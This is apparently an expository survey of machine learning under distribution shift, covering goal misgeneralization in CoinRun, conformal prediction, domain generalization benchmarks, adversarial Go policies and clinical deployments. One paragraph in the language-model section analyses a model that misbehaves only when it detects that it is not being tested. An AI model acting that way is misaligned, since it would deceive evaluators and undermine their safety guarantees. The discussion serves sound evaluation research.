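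Pretraining sometimes changes the line that relates a model's accuracy before a shift to its accuracy after it. On satellite images, networks pretrained on ImageNet did better both before and after the shift but stayed on the same line as networks without pretraining. On photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations, they followed a different line. ImageNet models that had never trained on CIFAR-10 lost less accuracy between its original and rebuilt test sets than models trained on it, which suggests that training on one dataset ties a model to that dataset's peculiarities.

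Drawing the line for a new environment requires scoring several models on labelled data from it. The line then predicts how the next model will perform there without further labels. This prediction is an extrapolation that no proof supports, and some environments have no line.

### Where the line breaks or reverses

Miller and colleagues themselves found a clear exception in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from breast cancer patients. Models are trained to detect tumour tissue, then tested on images from a hospital that supplied no training images and has its own staining and imaging methods. Models with 95% held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. On a plot of new-hospital accuracy against held-out accuracy, these models form a vertical line, the pattern expected from underspecification.

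The relation can also reverse. Suppose an animal's shape identifies its species 90% of the time everywhere, while the background identifies it 95% of the time in training and 20% in deployment. A classifier that goes by the background on a randomly chosen share $q$ of images, and by the shape otherwise, has these accuracies:

$$\text{training: } 90\% + 5q \text{ points}, \qquad \text{deployment: } 90\% - 70q \text{ points}.$$

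Every point gained on held-out data costs 14 points after the shift.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found reversals of this kind in Camelyon17. They retrained only the last layer of each of ten networks, with ten seeds and for one to ten passes over the data. Within nearly every network, accuracy at the new hospital fell as held-out accuracy rose. The differences in held-out accuracy were small, but the pattern became obvious when they used a training method that pushes classifiers to rely on different features.

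Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this reversal because those studies compared different networks after a fixed amount of training. When they plotted their own results the same way, the reversal disappeared and the plot showed a vertical line. They also found reversals, some weaker than others, in four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds. In such cases, an engineer who stops training when the held-out score peaks will stop at the wrong time.

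*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the correlation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data can also turn negative when the training data contain wrong labels and many features irrelevant to the task. To fit a wrong label, a model has to use something other than the real signal. It uses the irrelevant features, which do little harm until a shift changes them.

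Models' accuracies on the original and new data can fall close to a line overall even when the ranking of models reverses within a large group. Suppose model A beats model B at the hospital where both trained. At a second hospital, A is right for 80% of patients in a group that makes up three quarters of the total, and B for 82%. Among the remaining patients, A is right for 98% and B for 88%. A still wins overall, by 84.5% to 83.5%, although B is more accurate for the group containing most patients. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard benchmarks for subsets of examples on which the line fails. According to *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, an article from MIT LIDS, the laboratory where the research was done, some of the best chest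 X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another.

A search through many possible subsets will sometimes find a reversal by chance. A reversal is more believable if the members of the subset have something recognizable in common, which Salaudeen and colleagues report is true of their subsets. Their result weakens the argument, often drawn from the lines, that false cues must be rare in practice.

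*ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods for predicting a model's accuracy from unlabelled data and finds that they fail on datasets where subgroups are correlated with a strong false cue. On subgroups without such a cue, five of the methods worked reasonably well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. This fits the impossibility theorems, since it's impossible to tell from unlabelled inputs that a cue has stopped predicting the label.

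*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tests whether more accurate models are better at flagging unfamiliar inputs. Across 56 models, detection improved as accuracy rose to 76%, the level of an ordinary ResNet-50, and got slightly worse above that.

### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

A classifier that fails on new data gives wrong answers, but an agent that learns to act can also fail by remaining competent while pursuing a goal its designers didn't want. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure, which they called goal misgeneralization, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

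The best-known experiment by Langosco and colleagues uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward only when it reaches a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still ran and jumped skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. It had learned to move right, which had always earned the same reward as going to the coin.

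The formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's behaviour in the new environment. Let $\tau$ be a record of its observations and actions. Then $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is the probability of that record averaged over agents that each pursue some reward, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ is its probability averaged over rules for acting that aim at nothing in particular. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. An agent that gets stuck against a wall would fail the second condition. Langosco and colleagues calculated these probabilities only in a small grid world. For CoinRun they relied on the agent's visible behaviour and further tests, which favoured "move right" over "move towards the wall" as the agent's goal.

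An agent that ignores the coin will often bump into it anyway. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, found that an agent with no information about the coin got it 55.5% of the time, while the standard agent got it only 3.6 percentage points more often. The study suggests that even this advantage may come from skill at avoiding obstacles. Without the comparison, the standard agent's 59% success rate might look like evidence that it had partly learned to seek the coin.

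CoinRun is a case of underspecification, because moving right and finding the coin both earn the full reward in training. With every seed that Langosco and colleagues tried, the agent learned to move right, probably because that is easier to learn than finding a coin. So a failure that recurs across seeds doesn't show that the training data reward the wrong behaviour more than the intended one, since a learning algorithm can produce the same one of two equally rewarded behaviours each time.

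In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze. Nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered. When they then gave the agent a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

A little more variety in training helps a great deal. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent pursued the coin much more often in tests. Based on the follow-up study's baseline, an agent that ignored the coin would miss it in about 45% of those levels and so lose less than 1% of its total reward. Even that small loss was enough to shift the agent toward the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin placed at random within the last 20% of each level found coins anywhere.

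This remedy depends on someone noticing the ambiguity. Anyone who looks at CoinRun can see that the coin is always on the right, but a complex environment may contain many such coincidences. Unlabelled levels can show that the coin and the end of the level are sometimes in different places, but not which of the two earns the reward.

### Language models

In one experiment, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, a 2018 language model with 340 million parameters, five times with different random seeds. They fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the main held-out set.

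In the training data, when one sentence follows from another, the two tend to share many words, so a model can do well by counting shared words. That shortcut fails on a pair such as "the nurse called the pilot" and "the pilot called the nurse". Across random seeds, accuracy varied much more on a test made of such pairs than on the held-out set, and the rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.07. The pretraining seed mattered as well as the fine-tuning seed, so anyone who builds on a published model inherits an arbitrary choice of seed.

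The models also differed in how much they relied on stereotypes. In one task they rated how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". For each model, D'Amour and colleagues correlated the difference between the two ratings with the share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although all the models did about equally well on the task itself. The researchers conclude that a result on such a test describes one trained model and shouldn't be credited to an architecture or a training method.

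BERT is tiny by today's standards, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests two newer models that handle both images and text, Llama 3.2 (11 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion). The study fine-tuned them on sets of images in which the share with misleading cues rose in steps from 0% to 100%. Both models improved on kinds of misleading cues that had not occurred in fine-tuning but got worse on ordinary images, perhaps because they had learned a new shortcut, such as avoiding the obvious answer. A test on misleading images alone would have missed this decline.

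The training text may also contain known test questions along with their answers. Suppose a model has memorized 40% of the problems in a benchmark and can solve 60% of the others. It scores 76%. If researchers rewrite the problems with new names and numbers, the score falls to 60%, which is closer to what users would see. As with the rebuilt ImageNet, though, the new versions might be harder. To rule this out, researchers can rewrite problems that the model can't have seen and check that the score stays the same.

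A model might also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. Suppose it does nothing harmful in 3,000 independent trials. If real use resembled the trials, we could say with 95% confidence that it does harm in fewer than 0.1% of cases. But if the trials contain signs that they are tests, such as obviously invented company names, a model that misbehaves only when those signs are absent would produce the same results. The two-worlds argument applies here too, with the evaluator in the position of the learner.

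The total variation bound shows how similar the trials have to be to real use. If the best possible classifier can tell the two kinds of input apart only 55% of the time in an equal mixture, the total variation distance is 0.1 and the rate of harm can rise by at most 10 percentage points. At 90%, the distance is 0.8 and a clean record in the trials guarantees almost nothing. However, the evaluators' classifier may not be the best possible, and the model under test may detect differences that the classifier misses.

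## Experiments that test the guarantees

The models in the previous section had no guarantees about new data. Other researchers have tested methods that do have proven guarantees, measuring whether the guaranteed result appears. These experiments can't refute a theorem, but they can show which of its conditions failed.

### Same model, same questions, different settings

Most work on conformal prediction's exchangeability assumption examines what happens when the data change. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) kept the data and the trained model fixed and changed only how the model was run.

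The experiments varied numerical precision and temperature, two settings that operators often change after calibration. Operators lower the precision to save memory, storing a model's weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. Temperature is a number that divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. Lowering it concentrates probability on the options with the highest scores.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model's raw score for the wrong one is 2 higher than for the right one. At temperature $T$, the right answer gets a probability of $1/(1+e^{2/T})$, which is 27% at $T = 2$ and 1.8% at $T = 0.5$. The conformal score is one minus this probability, so it rises from 0.73 to 0.98. If calibration at $T = 2$ set the threshold at 0.75, the prediction set includes the right answer at $T = 2$ but omits it at $T = 0.5$. The model ranks the two answers the same way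 at both temperatures, so an accuracy test would show no change.

Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight small language models on four benchmarks, at three levels of precision and four temperatures. The table shows average coverage when the deployed model used 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5. The target was 90%. The last column uses the worst calibration setting for each model.

| Benchmark | Calibration matches deployment | Average mismatch | Worst mismatch |
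|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday questions) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBPedia-14 (sorting texts by topic) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions (choosing phone functions) | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

The guarantee held when the settings matched. When they didn't, the scores were no longer exchangeable, although the questions were.

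The size of the loss is hard to predict. Qwen2.5-7B had higher coverage on DBPedia-14 with mismatched settings than with matched ones, 94.6% against 90.8%. But when Doula and Mühlhäuser averaged over all four deployment temperatures, its worst-case coverage on the same benchmark was 22%, and its sets contained 0.22 labels on average, so most were empty. A likely cause is calibration at a low temperature, where an accurate model gives the right label a score near 0. This makes the threshold tiny, and few labels score that low at a high temperature.

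The paper concludes that temperature and precision can each cause the problem alone. The averages don't establish this, because the mismatched calibration settings differ from the deployed setting in both temperature and precision.

Their simplest remedy is to calibrate separately for each of the 12 combinations and use the largest threshold. That threshold is at least as high as the one calibrated for whichever combination is running, so the set contains every label that the correctly calibrated set would contain. Coverage is therefore at least 90% for every combination on the list, but the guarantee doesn't extend to temperatures that aren't on the list.

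In the tests, this restored coverage in almost every case. For the deployment setting in the table, the answer sets grew only slightly, from an average of 7.1 answers to 7.5 on MMLU-Pro, because low temperatures already tend to need high thresholds. The sets grew much more at other temperatures. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, the average set size across all four temperatures rose from 2.0 answers to 3.8, and coverage rose to between 96% and 99%, well above what the user asked for.

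Even the matched result on MMLU-Pro is modest. The calibrated models needed about seven answers per question to reach 90% coverage. Most questions there have ten options, so a method that ignored the question and dropped one option at random would reach the same coverage with nine.

### Eight tasks during the pandemic

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, tested conformal prediction on a naturally occurring shift. The eight tasks were to predict fields in a company's sales orders, such as the payment terms or the sales office. Lee trained on orders from before February 2020, calibrated on orders from February to July 2020 and tested on later ones, running each task with 50 different random seeds.

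All eight tasks spanned the same months, but their average coverage fell by between 0.1 and 77.1 percentage points. Coverage dropped from 90.8% to 13.7% for payment terms but stayed at 99.9% for the sales office. Exchangeability failed in every task, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them, and the theorem can't be used to predict which would lose much of their coverage.

Standard shift detectors were little help either. Lee ran three, including a classifier trained to tell old orders from new ones. All three detected a shift in all eight tasks, but their readings had a rank correlation of at most 0.19 with the loss of coverage. This evidence is thin, because with eight tasks a correlation of 0.19 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.8. One detector also used a cut-off of 0.002 instead of the conventional 0.1, so it would have flagged almost anything. The result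 is still plausible, because these detectors measure how much the inputs changed, and a predictor's coverage falls only if it relied on the inputs that changed.

In two of the worst tasks, the predictor relied mainly on the sales document number, and only about 2% of these numbers appeared in both the training and test periods. The sales office predictor relied mainly on the sales organization, where the overlap was 61%. New document numbers can't fully explain the drop in coverage, though. Lee repeated the experiment with orders from 2018 and 2019, and coverage fell far less even though the numbers would also have been new.

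As a warning sign that needs no test data, Lee proposes the share of a predictor's total feature importance that belongs to its top feature. This share's rank correlation with the loss of coverage was 0.83 across the eight tasks and 0.85 after adding eight datasets from other fields. I put limited weight on the second figure because four of the added datasets have no real shift, so coverage could hardly have dropped on them whatever the predictor relied on. The measure also worked much less well for neural networks and random forests than for the boosted decision trees in the main experiment.

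The same study tested adaptive conformal inference, whose long-run guarantee needs no assumption about the data. The method raised coverage by 48 to 72 percentage points on the three worst tasks. For one of them, predicting which of 459 sales groups handled an order, the prediction sets grew to include 74% to 89% of the groups, or at least 340. The guarantee held during the pandemic, but sets that large are not useful.

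### Reweighting for language models

Lin and colleagues tested their modified version of weighted conformal prediction on multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs and 16 models.

Coverage from ordinary conformal prediction fell well below 90% on some pairs for every model, and below 90% on more than half the pairs for several models. Reweighting raised every model's median coverage and made the sets modestly larger, but some pairs stayed below 90%. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees coverage of at least 90% minus a term for how much the scores differ between subjects. Measuring that term would require labels from the new subject.

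Any method that enlarged the sets might have raised coverage as much as the weights did. Lin and colleagues point out that coverage rose most on the pairs where the ordinary method did worst, and hardly changed where it was already adequate. But a uniformly higher threshold could produce a similar pattern, because the pairs with low coverage have the most room to improve.

The method also raises the threshold by design. It reserves some weight for an infinite score, and with an effective sample size of 100 this share provably lies between 1% and 9%. At 9%, the calibration scores hold only 91% of the total weight, so the threshold must cover about 99% of their weight to reach 90% of the total. A fairer test would raise the ordinary method's target until its sets were equally large, then compare coverage.

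### Nine methods for unseen environments

In domain generalization, the learner gets labelled data from several environments but none from the one where it will be used. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) and group DRO are two methods for this setting, and others train networks to produce similar features across environments. By 2020, dozens of papers had reported improvements over ordinary training.

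Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that much of this came from unequal tuning (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). They built DomainBed, a testbed with seven image datasets, and used it to compare nine algorithms, one of which was ordinary training. Every algorithm got the same network and the same 20 random choices of hyperparameters per test environment. They repeated everything three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

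A method for unseen environments also needs a rule for choosing its hyperparameters, and many papers had not stated one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three such rules. The table gives accuracy in the unseen environments, averaged over the datasets.

| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM | Group DRO | Best of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 67.2% |
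| Each training environment left out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 64.7% |
| Labelled data from the test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% | 69.4% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any rule. With a larger network and more varied training images than earlier papers had used, ordinary training also beat the best published results on four of the datasets.

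Results on one dataset, Colored MNIST, differ from the averages. The shape of a handwritten digit predicts its label 75% of the time in every environment, while its colour predicts the label 90% of the time in one environment, 80% in another and only 10% in the third. IRM was designed for this situation. When settings were chosen using labels from the test environment, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. When they were chosen using held-out data from the training environments, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%.

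The case where the third environment is the unseen one shows why. On held-out data from the other two, a network that uses colour scores 85% and one that uses shape scores 75%. Choosing settings by that score therefore favours those that make IRM behave like ordinary training, and the chosen network is then right 10% of the time in the third environment. IRM fails here because of how its settings were chosen, even though the invariance it assumes was present.

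On the other six datasets, IRM trailed ordinary training by 1.8 points even with labels from the test environment. Those datasets contain changes such as a switch from photographs to sketches, which alter the pictures but probably not the rule from picture to label. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves doubted that some of the tasks were sensible. Someone who wanted to classify cartoons would label a few cartoons, and it isn't obvious why a network that had seen only photographs should be able to classify them.

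### Do the benchmarks contain the right shifts?

Later work mostly confirmed the result on DomainBed. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a study in which additional tuning put ordinary training ahead of all recent specialized methods. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that methods that do well on artificial shifts still suffer large losses on the natural shifts in WILDS, a collection of ten datasets from real applications such as satellite imagery and tissue samples. It also describes NICO++, a benchmark of 200,000 images whose creators measured covariate and concept shift separately and found that earlier datasets covered only a narrow range of both.

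Ignoring a false cue usually lowers accuracy somewhat in the training environments, and it improves accuracy in the test environment only if the cue changes enough there. Where accuracy after a shift rises in line with held-out accuracy, as in many of the plots by Miller and colleagues, ignoring the cue lowers accuracy in both environments. The failure of invariance methods on such data is therefore weak evidence of how they would perform where a cue reverses.

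Colored MNIST does contain a reversal, but small changes to the benchmark can change the results. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth environment. The methods still did far worse in the reversed environment than in a typical one when the added environment had the usual correlation between colour and label, but most of that gap disappeared when its correlation was reversed. One training environment in which the cue fails may therefore matter more than the choice of algorithm, much as a few levels with a misplaced coin changed what the CoinRun agent learned.

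Pretraining also complicates the comparison. The networks in DomainBed had usually been pretrained on a large image collection, and some "unseen" test images closely resemble images in that collection. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) split the test images by how well the pretrained model already matched them to their labels. The specialized methods did very well on well-matched images, but on two datasets the pretrained model could do even better without further training. Every method struggled on poorly matched images, though the specialized ones beat ordinary training by up to 10%. Averaging over both kinds of images would hide much of this advantage.

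For some shifts, ordinary training on pooled data is provably not the best choice. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* studies the case where the labelling rule differs between environments and the learner has some description of each one. In the soft drink example, suppose 60% of the training examples come from regions where people say "soda" and 40% from regions where they say "pop". A pooled classifier given only the drink will predict "soda" everywhere and be wrong 40% of the time. A classifier that is also given the region can be right every time. In a new region, however, this works only if the description indicates which word people use there.

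*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that benchmarks for false cues often disagree, so that a method near the top of one does poorly on another. This also makes it hard for an engineer to pick a method from published scores.

### Do the inputs change, or the rule?

Importance weighting and weighted conformal prediction assume covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input does not. This is often reasonable for images, because a sketch of a cat has the same label as a photograph of one. The assumption may not hold for tabular data about people. For example, two workers with the same age, education and occupation may have very different chances of earning over $50,000 if one lives in California and the other in Puerto Rico.

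*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examines natural shifts in five tabular datasets, using 86,000 model configurations. To find out why a predictor got worse, one can compare its error under each environment's labels on the kinds of input that occur in both. Suppose its error rises from 10% in training to 25% in deployment. On the shared inputs, its error is 12% with the training environment's labels and 22% with the deployment environment's. Then 10 of the 15 points come from a changed relationship between inputs and labels, and the other 5 come from a change in how often different inputs occur.

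In the datasets used to build WhyShift, a testbed that labels distribution shifts by type, the most common shift was a change in the rule linking inputs to outputs. The covariate shift assumption, which holds that this rule stays fixed, was therefore false in many of the cases where a correction was most needed, and reweighting the inputs cannot repair a changed rule. WhyShift's developers warn that findings about algorithms from benchmarks dominated by covariate shift may not carry over to data where the rule changes.

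When the rule for predicting an outcome from tabular data changes between environments, the data may be missing a column. If the data recorded local wages, for example, the rule for predicting income might be much the same in both places. Collecting that column, or some labels from the new environment, is then likely to help more than changing the training algorithm.

### Predictors restricted to causes

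Invariance theory suggests predicting an outcome from its causes, not its consequences, because the causal relation should stay the same when other parts of the system change. Nastl and Hardt tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) on 16 tabular tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. For each task they selected the features that plausibly influence the outcome, trained predictors in some domains and tested them in others.

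Predictors that used every available feature were more accurate than those that used only causal features in all 16 tasks, both in the training domains and in the new ones. The causal predictors also lost at least as much accuracy in the new domains. Methods designed to find invariant relations did no better than standard methods trained on the same causal features.

The theorem and the experiment are compatible, as the regression example from the section on stated families of changes shows. There, $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. In the first environment, the predictor that uses both has a mean squared error of 0.91, and the causal one has an error of 10. Now let the noise in $X_2$ have variance $v$ after a shift. The first predictor's error becomes

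$$\frac{10 + 100v}{121},$$

which exceeds 10 only when $v$ is above 12. The relation between $X_2$ and $Y$ can become several times noisier and the causal predictor still loses. The theory protects against arbitrarily large interventions, and the shifts between these domains were apparently not that large.

One reply is that the causal assumption was false. *When Shift Happens* (2025) attributes results like these to hidden confounders, unrecorded causes that affect both the inputs and the label. If a confounder changes between domains, even the relation between the recorded causes and the label changes. A feature that isn't a cause can then help by providing information about the confounder. Rent, for example, is partly a consequence of income but also carries information about local wages.

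Another possible reply is that Nastl and Hardt chose the causal features by judgement and may have chosen wrongly. They checked this by reclassifying variables, and the findings held. For the tabular data people actually have, dropping useful features because they aren't causal seems unwise unless there is a specific reason to expect one of them to stop being predictive outside the training environment, as there was with the surgical ink in the skin-lesion photographs.

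### Self-play and the game of Go

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. The regret bounds described earlier imply that suitable learners playing against each other will approach a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

Suppose both players' average regret is at most $\epsilon$, and the first player's average payoff is $v$. Because the second player has low regret, no fixed reply would have held the first player's average payoff below $v - \epsilon$. The first player's average strategy, which mixes the strategies it played in proportion to how often it played them, therefore earns at least $v - \epsilon$ against any opponent. Because the first player also has low regret, no strategy earns more than $v + \epsilon$ against the second player's average strategy. So the first player's average strategy is within $2\epsilon$ of the best that any strategy can guarantee.

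Rock-paper-scissors can be scored as 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. After 10,000 rounds of multiplicative weights, $\epsilon$ is at most 0.0074, so no opponent can expect to score more than about 0.515 per round against the average strategy.

Go programs such as KataGo also learn by playing themselves, and they are far stronger than any human. But they deploy a recent version of a neural network instead of an average over all versions, and nobody has proved a regret bound for their training. Go has about $10^{170}$ legal positions, and self-play visits only the tiny fraction that arises when both sides play in KataGo's style.

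Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. An unexploitable program would lose at most half its games against any opponent if the players alternated colours, so KataGo was far from the strategy that the theory describes.

The adversary beats KataGo by getting it to build a ring of connected stones and then surrounding it. KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late to save the stones. The adversary isn't good at Go in the ordinary sense, but its trick also worked against other superhuman programs it had never played. People can learn it too, and a strong amateur on the research team used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help.

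Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*. KataGo's developers had already added positions with such rings to its training, but a newly trained attacker beat that version in 91% of games. For the second defence, the researchers alternated for several rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. A new attacker beat the final version in 81% of games. The third defence replaced the network with a different architecture, a vision transformer, but this version still lost 78% of games to an attacker.

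These figures are for programs from 2024 and earlier, and later versions may be harder to beat. The defended programs stopped some of the attacks they had trained on. Most of the new attacks that worked were variations on the same ring, which suggests that the programs had learned to handle particular examples of it but not to recognize the danger in general.

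## Observations of systems in use

Researchers mostly chose the new conditions in the experiments of the last two sections, so the results can't show how often such conditions occur in practice. Records of deployed systems can show this, at least for the places that keep them. But several things usually change at once when a system is deployed, and few users set up a comparison group.

### A sepsis model in American hospitals

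Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of US hospitals use software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported that it had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing gives 0.5.

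*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 for the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Random alerts at the same rate would have missed 82%. Only 12% of the model's alerts were correct. Of the 2,552 sepsis cases, it flagged only 183 that clinicians had not treated in time.

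In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave two reasons for the gap between the tool's claimed and measured accuracy. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team excluded the tool's scores after that point.

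Counting scores calculated after doctors intervene can greatly increase a model's measured AUC. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.63 before anyone intervenes, and that in 40% of sepsis patients an antibiotic order then pushes the score above that of every patient without sepsis. If evaluators count the later scores, the AUC becomes 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.63 = 0.78. Epic's first model used antibiotics as an input, and these carry information from the doctor's own judgement, like the surgical ink in the skin-lesion photographs.

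Part of the gap may come from a change in what was measured, which the study can't separate from differences between hospitals. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Singh himself said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently.

According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

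### The second version of the sepsis model

Epic released a new model in 2022. It uses boosted decision trees, and each hospital can fine-tune it on its own past patients. Epic's tests at three sites gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86.

Wong then led a larger study with a different team. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, starting when each one switched to the new model. To compare the sites, the researchers set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

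| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Visits with sepsis, among those scored | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of a usable score | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

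The AUCs match or exceed most of Epic's figures, but a hospital couldn't have relied on them to choose a threshold. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer of its cases than one would expect from the AUC.

MetroHealth has the highest AUC, yet a smaller share of its alerts were right than at Oregon, because sepsis is rarer among its patients. At MetroHealth, 96% of patients without sepsis never triggered an alert. With that rate, 60% of cases caught and Oregon's share of sepsis patients, the share of correct alerts would be

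$$\frac{0.60 \times 0.064}{0.60 \times 0.064 + 0.04 \times 0.936} \approx 51\%.$$

Under label shift, the share of alerts that are correct can more than double even if neither the model's alert rate among patients with the disease nor its alert rate among those without it changes.

The last row of the table concerns sepsis cases that the study excluded. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the study left out patients who already met the sepsis criteria by then. They made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model caught 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of all cases if the excluded ones count as missed.

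The new model beat the old one at all four sites. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The new model therefore relies much less than the old one on signs that clinicians already suspect sepsis. Each site had fine-tuned the new model, so the study doesn't show how it performs without local data.

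The alerts may also have caused some patients to meet the study's definition of sepsis, which requires a lab culture and antibiotics, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. A large effect is less likely because the team found no change in sepsis rates after the switch, and all four health systems had already been using alerts from the old model. The team did not measure whether patients were more likely to survive.

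By August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new model, but more than 100 organizations still used the old one. Researchers at Northwell Health searched for outside tests of Epic's prediction tools published since 2018 and found 22 studies covering 34 sites, according to TechTarget. Most hospitals therefore have no published figures for their own patients.

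### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Google developed a network that detects this damage in photographs, and the evidence before deployment was strong. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested it on 25,326 images from the national screening programme in Thailand, where clinics would use it. But all the images were gradable, meaning clear enough to diagnose.

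Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed a deep learning system in use and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. Nurses often had to take photographs for it in rooms that weren't dark enough. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to read.

Suppose the system rejects 21 of 100 photographs as ungradable and reads 95% of the other 79 correctly. It gets 75 right, so a quarter of all the photographs don't get a correct reading. The earlier study couldn't reveal this problem because it included no ungradable images.

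The system rejected blurred photographs, much as the classifiers described earlier may abstain on unfamiliar inputs. This is safer than guessing, but the original protocol then required the patient to see a specialist, even if the eye was healthy. Retinal networks that differ only in their random seed can also give different results on images from a new camera, but in this case the problem arose before the network made any diagnosis.

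The researchers then had eye specialists review the rejected images alongside the patients' records, instead of having the clinic refer those patients automatically, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. A larger study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, covered 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate at detecting disease that threatened sight, and a specialist checked every image as a safeguard. Clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, some for disease and others for ungradable images or poor eyesight.

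Beede and colleagues had no comparison group, so their study can't establish whether the clinics did better or worse with the system. The alternative, having nurses make the first assessment of the photographs, was also imperfect because the nurses varied in skill.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial compared software-supported mammography screening with Sweden's usual procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the software-supported group, the software assessed the images, assigned them to one or two radiologists and highlighted suspicious areas. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the trial randomly assigned 53,043 women to this procedure and 52,872 to the usual one.

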